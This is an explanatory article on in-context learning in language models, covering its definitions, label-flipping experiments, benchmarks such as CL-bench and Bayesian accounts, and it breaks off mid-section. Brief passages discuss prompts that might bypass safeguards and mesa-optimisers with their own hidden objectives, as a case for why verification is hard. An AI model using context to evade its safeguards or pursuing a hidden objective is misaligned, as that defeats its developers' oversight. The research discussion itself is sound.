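# In-context learning and why its behaviour is hard to characterise and verify

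## What in-context learning is and what it would mean to verify it

In-context learning is a language model's ability to change what it does in response to examples, instructions or feedback in its input, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed. The following prompt is a small case:

```
butter → dax
garden → wug
pillow → dax
window → wug
coffee →
```

Each of the first four lines is a *demonstration* (or "shot"), an input paired with an output, and the last line is a query. The labels are invented, so a model has to work out from the prompt how to use them. The answer "dax" fits the rule that words with a doubled letter are dax. But the four demonstrations also fit the rule that soft things are dax and everything else is wug, which makes coffee wug. The prompt doesn't determine which rule is right, so the answer depends on the model's *prior*, the probability it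 gives each rule before it sees any evidence in the prompt. The prior comes from training.

### What changes and what stays fixed

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After each batch, an optimisation procedure called gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to give the actual next tokens a higher probability. *Post-training* then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and refuse some requests, using supervised examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. In ordinary use the weights are fixed, and a user controls only the *context*, which is everything the model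 reads before its next output, including instructions, examples, earlier conversation, documents and the results of tools. The *context window* is the maximum number of tokens the model can read at once.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process tokens in a stack of layers. Every position in the text has a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and each layer reads from it and adds its result back. *Attention heads* move information between positions by giving each earlier token a weight and bringing in a mixture of what those positions hold. *Feedforward layers* transform each position separately. The numbers these components produce on a given input are the model's *activations*.

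At the arrow after "coffee", attention heads can bring in information about the four words and their labels, and later layers turn that information into a probability for "dax". Swapping the labels in the demonstrations changes the activations, and perhaps the answer, but not the weights. The effect disappears in a new conversation without the prompt.

### From learning to learn to GPT-3

The idea that a network can learn with its weights frozen is older than language models. In *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation*, Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell (2001) trained recurrent networks, which read input step by step and feed signals from earlier steps into later ones, on many different functions. One training set drew on the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs (AND, OR, XOR and so on), with 256 examples of one function before the next began. At each step the network also received the correct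 answer to the previous example. With the weights frozen after training, the error jumped each time the function changed and fell again within about ten examples. A larger network learned new quadratic functions of two variables from about 30 examples.

Younger and colleagues also examined what the networks stored. For the Boolean functions, the memory cells held a binary code identifying which of the sixteen functions was being used. A network of the same size, trained on a continuous family of functions with three parameters, stored three continuous values. So the same design either selected a function from a list or estimated one from data, depending on the tasks it was trained on.

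Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) applied the approach to reinforcement learning in *RL²*. A slow algorithm tuned a recurrent network's weights over many tasks, and the network's activations carried a fast algorithm for the task at hand. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) reports a similar result and adds that the learned procedure can differ starkly from the one that trained the weights, including in its effective learning rate and how it explores. This matters for verification because knowing exactly how a network was trained does not reveal what procedure it runs on its inputs.

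Whereas these researchers built their training data to produce fast learners, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, only to predict the next token of ordinary text. They then tested it on more than two dozen datasets without any further training. They described pretraining as an outer loop and adaptation to a prompt as an inner loop, which they called "in-context learning". Their tests had three settings: an instruction alone (zero-shot), one demonstration (one-shot), and as many demonstrations as fitted into the 2,048-token window, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 64.3% zero-shot to 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. On many tasks the gap between the settings grew with model size.

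The gains were uneven. With demonstrations in the prompt, GPT-3 correctly removed stray symbols from about 67% of words but restored fewer than 1% of words spelled backwards. It did better with invented vocabulary. When told that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, it wrote a sensible sentence about a girl who got excited during a game of tag and started doing farduddles.

Brown and colleagues left open whether such cases involve *task learning*, in which the model learns a new rule from the context, or *task recognition*, in which the context picks out a task the model learned in training. They chose terms that were neutral between the two, and thought the answer probably varied by task. They thought GPT-3 must have learned translation in pretraining, while its use of nonsense words looked more like something it learned from the prompt.

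### Three definitions

Researchers have since used "in-context learning" for at least three things, and results about one do not automatically hold for another.

In-context learning most often means few-shot learning. The experimenter gives the model K demonstrations and a query, and records *few-shot accuracy*, the share of queries that the model answers correctly. *When Context Sticks* (2026) still defines the term as learning tasks from a few demonstrations. Brown and colleagues originally used it more broadly, also counting an instruction with no demonstrations. *Nested Learning* (2025) criticises later formal work for narrowing a general idea to transformers trained on next-token prediction.

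A different tradition looks at prediction error along a text. The *loss* on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reports that loss falls roughly as a power law with a token's position in the context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into a score by comparing the average loss at the 500th token with that at the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reversed the sign, so that higher is better, and named the result the *token-loss difference*:

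Δ = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

Its advantage is that nobody has to choose a task. But the text itself affects the number. The average loss at position n splits into two parts, Lₙ = Hₙ + Dₙ, where Hₙ is the uncertainty that remains for a perfect predictor that has read everything before that position, and Dₙ is the model's shortfall from that predictor. The difference is then

Δ = (H₅₀ − H₅₀₀) + (D₅₀ − D₅₀₀)

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that the remaining uncertainty cannot rise as the context grows, so long as the statistics of the text do not shift with position. A perfect predictor would therefore have a positive score on most text, and the text would determine how large that score is. A poor model can score higher than the perfect predictor by doing badly at token 50 and catching up by token 500.

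This may help explain a result that Olsson and colleagues found strange. After an early stage of training, their models all had about the same score, from a tiny two-layer model to one with 13 billion weights. The large models were better at every position, but most of their advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, and the subtraction removes it. On few-shot accuracy, however, GPT-3's larger versions were clearly better in-context learners. The score is even harder to interpret for images. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that when a model predicts an image pixel by pixel, loss is highest for the first pixels and near the centre of the picture, so a difference between two positions partly measures where the subject of the picture is.

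Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, propose the widest definition. Take any task in which a system makes a series of predictions from a series of observations o₁, …, oₜ. The task is non-trivial if the best policy that sees the whole history does better than the best policy that sees only the current observation and the time:

E[L(π\*(o₁, …, oₜ))] < E[L(π\*(oₜ, t))]

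Here L is the loss and π\* is the best policy given that information. (The paper prints the inequality reversed, but its wording makes the meaning clear.) On this view, training on any such task will produce some kind of in-context learning. The definition covers instructions, explanations, time series and role-play, such as a prompt that presents the answer as the work of a masterful French translator. It also covers working out what a pronoun refers to.

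The definitions disagree on quite ordinary cases.

| Case | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference | Broad sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dax and wug prompt | Counts | Too short to register | Counts |
| A written instruction with no demonstrations | Does not count | Largely cancels out | Counts |
| A long random string that repeats | No task to score | Counts strongly | Counts, as a minimal case |
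| A user's correction during a conversation | Does not count | Only as part of an average | Counts |

An instruction usually comes at the start, so it makes the 50th and the 500th token easier to predict by a similar amount and cancels out. Whether copying counts as in-context learning is more contentious. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model can continue with "sat on the mat" by finding the earlier "cat" and repeating what followed. Olsson and colleagues call this a simple form of few-shot learning, although the text contains no input-output pairs. Lampinen and colleagues emphasise that a model trained on a simple memory task can store and reproduce patterns that never occurred in its training. Yin and Steinhardt also found that the attention heads that matter most for one measure, when disabled, are different from those that matter most for the other.

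An obvious objection to the broad sense is that it is uninformative because it covers nearly everything a language model does. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this. They reply that most people would accept the case of a model that reads a definition new to it and then answers questions with it. They think it is a small step from there to a model that uses novel names earlier in a passage to predict later words. This shows continuity between the cases but doesn't make them equally interesting, and Lampinen and colleagues say that how far the learning generalises has to be studied separately for each kind.

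The broad sense is still the right one for questions of safety, because deployed models read instructions, corrections and documents far more often than lists of demonstrations. Recent testing has also moved towards the broad sense. *CL-bench* (2026) places fictional legal systems, newly created financial instruments and unfamiliar procedures in the context and tests whether models can apply them. The drawback is that most theoretical and mechanistic research covers only learning from demonstrations, so further argument is needed to apply its findings to other kinds of in-context learning. The boundary of the definition is also becoming less clear, because some systems now learn from the input by updating their weights during use, which the definition excludes.

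### What it means to characterise and to verify

To *characterise* in-context behaviour is to give a rule that predicts what the model will do across a stated set of contexts. To *verify* a claim about that behaviour is to give evidence that the claim holds across such a set. One can be done without the other. For example, an engineer might verify that a model outputs only "dax" or "wug" on a certain set of prompts without being able to predict which.

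A usable rule often needs more conditions than expected. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes models that learned one way of grouping things in training and were then given a conflicting one in the prompt. As the number of demonstrations grew, the grouping in the prompt overtook the one learned in training. A rule that left out the number of demonstrations would be wrong in some of those cases.

Claims about behaviour also differ in strength, and the evidence that supports a weak one can be nearly worthless for a strong one.

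The weakest concerns *one context*. Someone who wants to know how a model continues the dax and wug prompt can run the model on it. One run may not be enough, because software usually picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. But anyone with access to the model can read the probability of "dax" directly.

A claim about the *average over a distribution of contexts* is more useful, for example that the model follows the doubled-letter rule in at least 99.9% of prompts drawn by some fixed procedure. Random sampling can support this. If 3,000 independently drawn prompts produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to prompts drawn by the same procedure. An average can also hide a pattern, such as a model counting some numbers less accurately than others. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language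 Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that GPT-4 counted much less accurately when the right answer was an uncommon number such as 83 than when it was a common one such as 100.

The strongest kind of claim is about *every context in a set*. One counterexample refutes it, and testing alone can prove it only by covering the whole set. This is feasible for small sets. The four demonstrations can be ordered in 24 ways, so with 100 query words there are 2,400 prompts, and a computer can run them all. Other sets are too large to test in full. If any ten tokens may precede the demonstrations, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different openings. Verifying a claim about such a set requires a mathematical argument, or knowledge of the model's internals, that covers the untested cases.

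Anwar and colleagues write such claims as f|_A ≈ g, meaning that the model f behaves like the function g on the set of inputs A. Anyone using this notation has to specify A, which reporting a benchmark score does not require. Anwar and colleagues also distinguish between capabilities that are absent from a model, partly present and robustly present. Finding some contexts where a capability appears is enough to show that it is partly present, but claims that it is absent or robustly present apply to every context in a set. Developers would like to show that dangerous capabilities are absent.

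### The problem as Anwar and colleagues posed it

Anwar and colleagues put in-context learning first among 18 challenges for *assurance*, by which they mean any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned with its developer's intent. They call in-context learning a black box and argue that developers who don't know how it works cannot easily predict how a context will alter a deployed model's behaviour, possibly enabling dangerous capabilities or bypassing safeguards. Olsson and colleagues had raised a similar concern two years earlier about behaviour after a long context. Neither paper claims that verification is impossible, and a fuller argument that it is hard needs several more premises.

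The survey contrasts two explanations of in-context learning. The first is that it is sophisticated pattern-matching, in which the context selects and adapts heuristics that the model learned in pretraining and that are tied to its training data. The second is that it is learned optimisation, or *mesa-optimisation*, meaning that training has produced a network that itself runs an optimisation process, with its own objective, on the data in the context.

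Anwar and colleagues find both accounts incomplete. The pattern-matching theories mostly address demonstrations and leave out interactive feedback, learning several tasks in sequence, and learning novel tasks. As an example of an apparently novel task, their survey cites Gemini 1.5, which learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from instructional material in its context. The case for learned optimisation rests on mathematical constructions and controlled experiments, mostly with simple problems such as linear regression. These show that transformers can work this way, but not that a model trained on ordinary text does. Even for linear regression, researchers disagreed about which algorithm the network runs.

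A context that only selects among behaviours from training can still bring one out in a situation where nobody expected or wanted it. This risk would remain even if a thorough study of those behaviours could bound what any prompt can bring out. An internal optimiser with its own objective, or mesa-optimiser, might do something that no such study would find. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of mesa-optimisers in their models, but they did not find the selection, or pattern-matching, view very reassuring either.

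## Recognising a familiar task and learning a new one

Brown and colleagues left open whether demonstrations help a model recognise a task from training or teach it a new one. The difference matters because whoever writes the prompt can add to what the model learned in training only if demonstrations can teach it new tasks.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, turned the contrast into something researchers can test. Take a prompt with inputs x₁, …, x_K, their labels y₁, …, y_K, and a query x. A model relies on task recognition alone if its answer depends on which inputs and which labels appear, but not on which label goes with which input:

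p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

A model can recognise sentiment classification from a few film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", and then answer from what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, the model also needs to see which label goes with which input, because a new mapping appears only in the examples.

### What each account predicts

Suppose the demonstrations are film reviews, half of them favourable, and the experimenter scores the model's answers against the true sentiment. The experimenter can label the demonstrations correctly, choose each label by coin toss, or flip every label, so that "a wonderful film" is labelled "negative". The experimenter can also replace the two labels with "foo" and "bar" and score the answers against the new labels.

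| Labels in the demonstrations | Accuracy under recognition alone | Accuracy under learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | High from the start | Rises with more demonstrations |
| Random | As high as with correct labels | About 50% |
| All flipped | As high as with correct labels | Falls towards 0% |
| "Foo" and "bar" | About 50% | Rises with more demonstrations |

Correct labels, the ordinary case, do little to separate the accounts, which is why researchers started tampering with the labels.

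However, a model may follow flipped labels without learning anything new. If its training data included sarcasm and games of opposites, it may already be able to give the opposite sentiment and need the pairs only to identify that as the task. The test can therefore show that a model isn't learning the task from the pairs if it ignores them, but using them may only mean that it is selecting a task it learned in training.

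### The label experiments of 2022 and 2023

The four best-known experiments used models that are now several generations old. Their disagreements come largely from choices of model and measure that still matter, so the experiments are worth knowing as history.

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of replacing the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. It covered six language models, from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, to GPT-3, and scored each by the probability of the label given the input and, separately, by the probability of the input given the label. With 16 demonstrations, random labels usually lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

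Other changes to the prompt lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels from inputs. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model what the inputs look like, which labels are possible and how to lay out an answer. They wrote that the models did not learn new tasks at test time if learning means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels, but that they did if learning is defined more loosely as adapting to the prompt.

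Min and colleagues' own results already contained exceptions. When every label was wrong, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, lost nearly 10 points in classification. On a set of financial news sentences, it lost nearly 14 even with random labels. If the model were only recognising a familiar task, we would not expect losses that large. The team also had the resources to test GPT-3 and the study's other large model on only six of the 26 datasets.

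Theory seemed to support them at first. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved that if pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can pick up those tasks efficiently from demonstrations without changing its weights. They describe the process as more about identifying a task than learning it. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the tasks are already in the pretraining mixture.

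Pan and colleagues then separated the two abilities by experiment. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights, on 16 classification datasets with correct labels, random labels, or abstract labels such as digits. They randomly reassigned digits to classes for every prompt, because even digits have associations from pretraining ("0" leans negative).

Accuracy with random labels was better than chance even in the smallest models. It was about 10 points above chance for the smallest GPT-3 with eight demonstrations, but it hardly improved with model size or more demonstrations. Accuracy with abstract labels started low and rose with both. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well on abstract labels as on the correct ones. Accuracy with abstract labels rose more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence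 follows from another.

This explains much of what Min and colleagues saw, since most of their models had 13 billion weights or fewer. It also suggests that a single few-shot score mixes two abilities that change at different rates. A follow-up, *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024), found that recognition and learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition went with worse few-shot performance.

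Flipped labels are a harder test because the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels on six two-way classification tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped, while that of small models barely changed. If text-davinci-002 had reversed every answer, its accuracy would have fallen to 9.7%, so it mostly followed the flipped labels.

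Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges as models get larger. But the accuracy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, fell only to chance, and they grouped it with the small models because it behaved like them. Size therefore only loosely describes the difference between the two groups, which also differed in training data and method.

"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" compared Google's PaLM models with their instruction-tuned versions, called Flan-PaLM, to isolate the effect of instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions. The tuning helped with invented labels: the 8-billion-weight Flan-PaLM beat its untuned counterpart by 9.6 points on "foo" and "bar". But it made the models less likely to follow flipped labels. Accuracy was scored against the original labels, so a model that followed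 the flipped ones would score below chance. PaLM's accuracy dropped as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model went below chance. The tuned models were therefore better at learning a mapping when they had no expectations about the labels, but worse at overriding existing expectations. Not all instruction-tuned models share this weakness, since text-davinci-002, which followed flipped labels so well, came from OpenAI's own instruction-tuned family.

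Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities models gave to each label as well as the answers they picked. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks, with every number of demonstrations that fitted in the context. When a model could do the task, random labels in the demonstrations almost always lowered the probability it gave to the right answer, sometimes with little change in accuracy. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations. Min and colleagues had missed most of it because they measured accuracy-type scores at a fixed 16 demonstrations, mostly on smaller models.

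They also built a task that could not have been in the training data. They showed models private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked who had written each one. Every model but one did better than chance, and larger models did better still. The models may already have known what author identification is, but they could not have known how these two people write to each other.

Kossen and colleagues found that when labels were flipped, models' accuracy measured against the flipped labels rose well above chance, but their confidence levelled off below what the same models reached with ordinary labels. They concluded that pretraining leaves a preference that demonstrations cannot fully remove, and they dispute Wei and colleagues' finding that large models override their priors. The disagreement is partly about what counts as overriding a prior, because Wei and colleagues counted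 which label a model picked, and a model can pick the flipped label while being less confident in it. The claim that the preference is permanent is weaker than the rest, because it is extrapolated from a plateau in models whose context windows were already full.

Another result counts against treating these models as ordinary learning algorithms. Kossen and colleagues gave them equal numbers of demonstrations with normal and flipped labels, in different orders. An ideal learner would make the same predictions whatever the order, but the models favoured whichever type of label appeared closer to the query.

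### Tests with material absent from training

Sentiment classification is a poor test of new learning, because every language model's training data contains so much about sentiment. Recent studies use artificial problems and invented documents instead.

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, and that how well it works is a question for experiment. The definition comes from the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a learner must, with high probability, reach a low error rate after enough examples. The experiments in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* covered four models and nine families of formal tasks, with up to 100 demonstrations and 1.89 million predictions per model.

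As demonstrations were added, accuracy rose steadily, and the choice of model and the wording of the prompt mattered less. But performance fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the demonstrations, especially with prompts that had the model write out its reasoning first. Accuracy also varied considerably between formally similar tasks. De Wynter takes these results to mean that the models pick up regularities in the prompt and have limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks.

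A model can fail to pick up a rule from demonstrations even when the rule is familiar. Parity, or whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, is a common programming exercise. Yet *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) reports that in-context learning with a model of about 30 billion weights stayed near chance on several versions of parity after 100 examples. Another method, in which a language model searched over short programs and kept the one that did best on held-out examples, got every version right. Anyone who tests for a dangerous capability with demonstrations alone might therefore miss it.

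*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared learning from examples in a prompt with updating the weights on the same examples. The researchers wrote artificial grammars in which, for instance, one symbol is equally likely to expand into "9 8 7" or "8 7", and larger symbols expand into sequences of smaller ones. The models saw only sample strings, with no instructions. The researchers then tested whether a model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than strings with a single edit that broke the grammar. The score, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen grammatical string above a randomly chosen broken one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

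Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models, all of which eventually scored above 0.99 with fine-tuning. With 32 example strings in the prompt instead, the Qwen and Mistral families averaged 0.78, Llama-2 0.77 and Llama-3 only 0.59, so neither size nor a newer version guaranteed a better result. When they changed the grammar after the examples, fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods worked only for the smallest change.

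Scores near 0.78 are fair evidence of task learning, because the grammars were made up for the experiment. But when Qwen-2.5-7B learned the same grammar from a prompt, it did worst with tokens that had barely occurred in pretraining, whereas fine-tuning was much less sensitive to the choice of tokens. A learner working purely from the strings in the prompt would do equally well with any tokens. So even when the rule is new, the model depends on what it learned about the tokens in training. The largest of these models had 13 billion weights, and none had instruction tuning, so the results are weak evidence of how well current frontier models would do.

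The broadest test of this kind is *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It has 500 contexts written by specialists, who spent about 20 hours on each one and its tasks. Some of the material is fictional, some is real but with altered facts or definitions, and some is too recent or obscure for models to have learned much of it. In one case, the model reads the documentation of an invented drone-delivery system and has to turn an operator's requests into strict pseudocode. The contexts average about 10,400 tokens, and just over half of the 1,899 tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. To check that the answers come from the documents, Dou and colleagues ran a model on the tasks without the context, and it solved fewer than 1%.

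In the first tests on *CL-bench*, ten leading models solved 17.2% of tasks on average, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average was only 11.8% in the category that asks models to work out laws from data or to reason within a simulated environment. Many failures occurred because models ignored what the context said. By June 2026 the open model MiniMax M3 had scored 20.5%, still below GPT-5.1. These figures don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable than GPT-5.1.

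The scoring rule also makes the results look worse than a more lenient rule might. As Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains, a task counts as solved only if the response meets every one of its criteria. Tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would fully solve such a task only about 17% of the time. Criteria within a task are surely not independent, but a model could still have a low solving rate after learning most of what a document teaches. The strict score is still the relevant one for a user who needs the whole procedure carried out correctly.

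### What would count as a new task

Even when the legal system in a *CL-bench* context is fictional, a model has practised finding the relevant article, checking its conditions and drawing a conclusion many times in training. One could say the same of the author-identification task. Pan and colleagues concede that a model in their own experiment might map the patterns in the demonstrations back to concepts from pretraining, which would arguably be an advanced form of task recognition.

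Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, show how far recognition can stretch in this way. They start from the theory that a model weighs the tasks it knows by how well each explains the prompt. A task with zero probability in pretraining then keeps zero probability however many demonstrations the prompt contains, so the model can never select it. But a system may still carry out the task as a series of steps, each of which is a task it knows. With K steps and N demonstrations, Tong and colleagues bound the error by

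Σₖ (βₖ e^(−αₖN) + εₖ)

where the sum runs over the K steps. Here αₖ is how quickly the demonstrations rule out rivals to the right subtask, βₖ collects difficulties that more demonstrations do not change, and εₖ is the gap between the real model and the idealised one. The errors add up, so one badly identified step can ruin the whole.

A model's accuracy depends heavily on how well the demonstrations narrow down the task. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both "name the capital" and "name the largest city", which give different answers for the United States. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rules out capitals. In a related test, models had to name the sport associated with a country. Qwen3-235B was right 20% of the time with eight ambiguous demonstrations and 60% of the time with eight that pointed to a single rule.

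Tong and colleagues study unfamiliar instructions in a similar way. They had the same model do three-digit addition, but the demonstrations showed a multiplication sign between the numbers and gave their sum as the answer. As the number of demonstrations grew to 50, the model's probabilities for the correct digits stabilised. When the wrong sign changed from one demonstration to the next, the probabilities kept fluctuating. A model can adjust to consistent misuse of a symbol because the misuse stays the same while each demonstration adds evidence about the task.

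To test composition, the researchers trained Llama 3.2-3B on six-digit addition and a few simple operations, then asked it for seven-digit sums. To add 4,213,758 and 1,502,964, a model can add the first six digits of each (571,671), multiply by ten, and add the sum of the last digits (12) to get 5,716,722. Results were steadier with a plan made of operations the model had practised than with one that required other seven-digit additions along the way. The second plan did worse than answering directly. The researchers supplied both plans, so the experiment shows that a model can carry out a composition, but not whether it would find one.

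*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) takes a middle position, describing in-context learning as extrapolation from what the model learned in training, with the context setting the direction. This account fits most of the evidence above but doesn't specify where extrapolation stops.

A stricter definition comes from Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*. On their account a model learns a new skill if it can fit data from a function outside the class of functions it learned in pretraining. Researchers can check this in small transformers when they generated all the training data themselves. Nobody can list the functions in a web-scale corpus, however, and even a full list would leave the choice of grain open. A network trained on a thousand straight lines that then fits another line has met a new function but a familiar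 class. (Whether such a network falls back on its training lines or estimates the new one depends on how it was trained.)

If any chain of familiar steps counts as a familiar task, then no task is new, because every computation breaks down into elementary operations that a capable model has seen. The claim that a model only recognises tasks then becomes trivially true and is no longer useful for safety. A model with 1,000 reliable operations can combine them into 10¹⁵ five-step plans, and testing each operation separately would not show what most of those plans do.

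A more useful standard is how much of the information that determines the right answers to unseen queries is available only in the context. This makes novelty a matter of degree. Deciding whether "foo" means positive or negative takes a single bit of information from the demonstrations, and the rest comes from training. The private messages had to supply two writers' habits. A *CL-bench* document supplies a whole body of rules, and a model's near-total failure without it is a direct measure of how much the document contributes. By this standard, the benchmark's tasks are new even if every step in solving them is familiar, and an evaluator who had checked every step would still need to know the document's contents to predict the answer.

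## In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis from how probable it was beforehand and how well it explains the evidence. In the Bayesian account of in-context learning, a model starts with a prior over tasks, and each demonstration in the prompt raises the probability of the tasks that explain it well. Recognising a familiar task and learning a less familiar one are then parts of the same calculation. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that language models do this calculation implicitly, as a by-product of learning to predict text. If they are right, anyone who knew a model's prior and how it weighs evidence could calculate its answers to untried prompts, which would help with verification.

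### Inferring a hidden task

Xie and colleagues start from the fact that documents are coherent. A short biography usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that works out early on what kind of document it is reading will predict the rest better, so pretraining rewards it for doing so. When a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, the same ability can pick out the relation between name and nationality and make "Polish" the likely answer for Marie Curie. In symbols:

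p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x)

Here x is the context, y is an answer to the query, and c is a hidden task, which Xie and colleagues call a concept. The *posterior* p(c | x) is the probability that c is the task given the context, and p(y | c) is the probability of the answer y if c is the task.

One difficulty is that prompts don't look much like pretraining documents. A prompt may jump from "German" at the end of one demonstration to "Mahatma Gandhi" at the start of the next, which a biography wouldn't do, and each such join adds noise. Xie and colleagues studied documents produced by hidden Markov models, which move at random between unobserved states and emit tokens as they go. They proved that the model's answers still approach the best possible ones as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each demonstration carries more information about the task than the joins add in noise. Longer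 demonstrations help because they contain more information per join.

They also built a small artificial dataset of 1,000 documents with five hidden tasks. Transformers and LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) trained on it both learned in context, and did better with more and longer demonstrations. In-context learning failed when the training documents all came from one hidden task, or when the prompt used a task outside the original five.

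A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses this account to explain why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments. Such labels remove only one of the prompt's several clues to the task. The post also describes a harder case, in which GPT-3 almost perfectly learned an artificial task that labelled sports as animals, and vegetables as sports. It suggests that the hidden task may have several parts, such as a topic and a way of shuffling labels, so that a model can infer a new combination of familiar parts.

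Some of Xie and colleagues' own results don't follow from the theory. A 12-layer transformer and an LSTM predicted held-out text about equally well, with losses of 1.33 and 1.35, but the transformer's in-context accuracy was 81% and the LSTM's was 96%. The theory assumes that a model has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, so it can't explain this difference in accuracy.

### Why a task can take over suddenly

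Suppose only two tasks, c and c′, are in play. Dividing Bayes' rule for one by Bayes' rule for the other gives

p(c | x) / p(c′ | x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]

The left side is the odds of c against c′ after the model has read the context. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much better c explains the context. If the demonstrations are independent once the task is fixed, each contributes its own ratio rᵢ, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

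log odds = log prior odds + log r₁ + log r₂ + … + log r_N

The probability of c is then 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). This function of the log odds is an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid.

In the dax and wug prompt, all four demonstrations fit both rules, so every likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. A hundred more words that fit both rules would not change the odds. "Pebble → dax" would strongly favour the doubled-letter rule, because the word has a doubled letter but pebbles are hard.

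An unusual task, such as classifying sentiment with flipped labels, might have prior odds of 1 to 999 relative to the ordinary task. If each demonstration is three times as probable under the unusual task as under the ordinary one, the odds after N demonstrations are 3^N to 999.

| Demonstrations | Probability of the unusual task | Probability if evidence grows as √N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
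| 3 | 3% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 42% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 69% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 98% | 3% |
| 40 | Almost 100% | 51% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 98% |

In the middle column, each demonstration adds about 1.1 to the log odds. The probability still hardly moves at first, then rises from 3% after three demonstrations to 98% after ten. Someone who tested the model with only zero and three demonstrations and extrapolated linearly would expect about 9% at ten.

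The last column shows what happens if N demonstrations count only as much as √N would under Bayes' rule. The halfway point moves from just over 6 demonstrations to about 40, so a test that stops at ten no longer catches the change. Someone who can read the model's probabilities has an advantage over someone who sees only its answers, because the log odds start moving with the first demonstration. But they would still need to know how the evidence accumulates to predict when the change will come.

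### Fitting the curve to real models

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same arithmetic describes pretrained models. One task was a three-label version of the flipped-label problem. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences from financial news whose labels (positive, neutral and negative) had swapped meanings, and measured the probability it assigned to the swapped label.

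They also used *activation steering*, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations during a run. They averaged the model's activations over examples of one behaviour, subtracted the average for the opposite behaviour, and added a multiple m of the difference to one layer. For the news sentences, the two behaviours were ordinary and swapped labelling. Their equation for the log odds of the unusual behaviour is

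log odds = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

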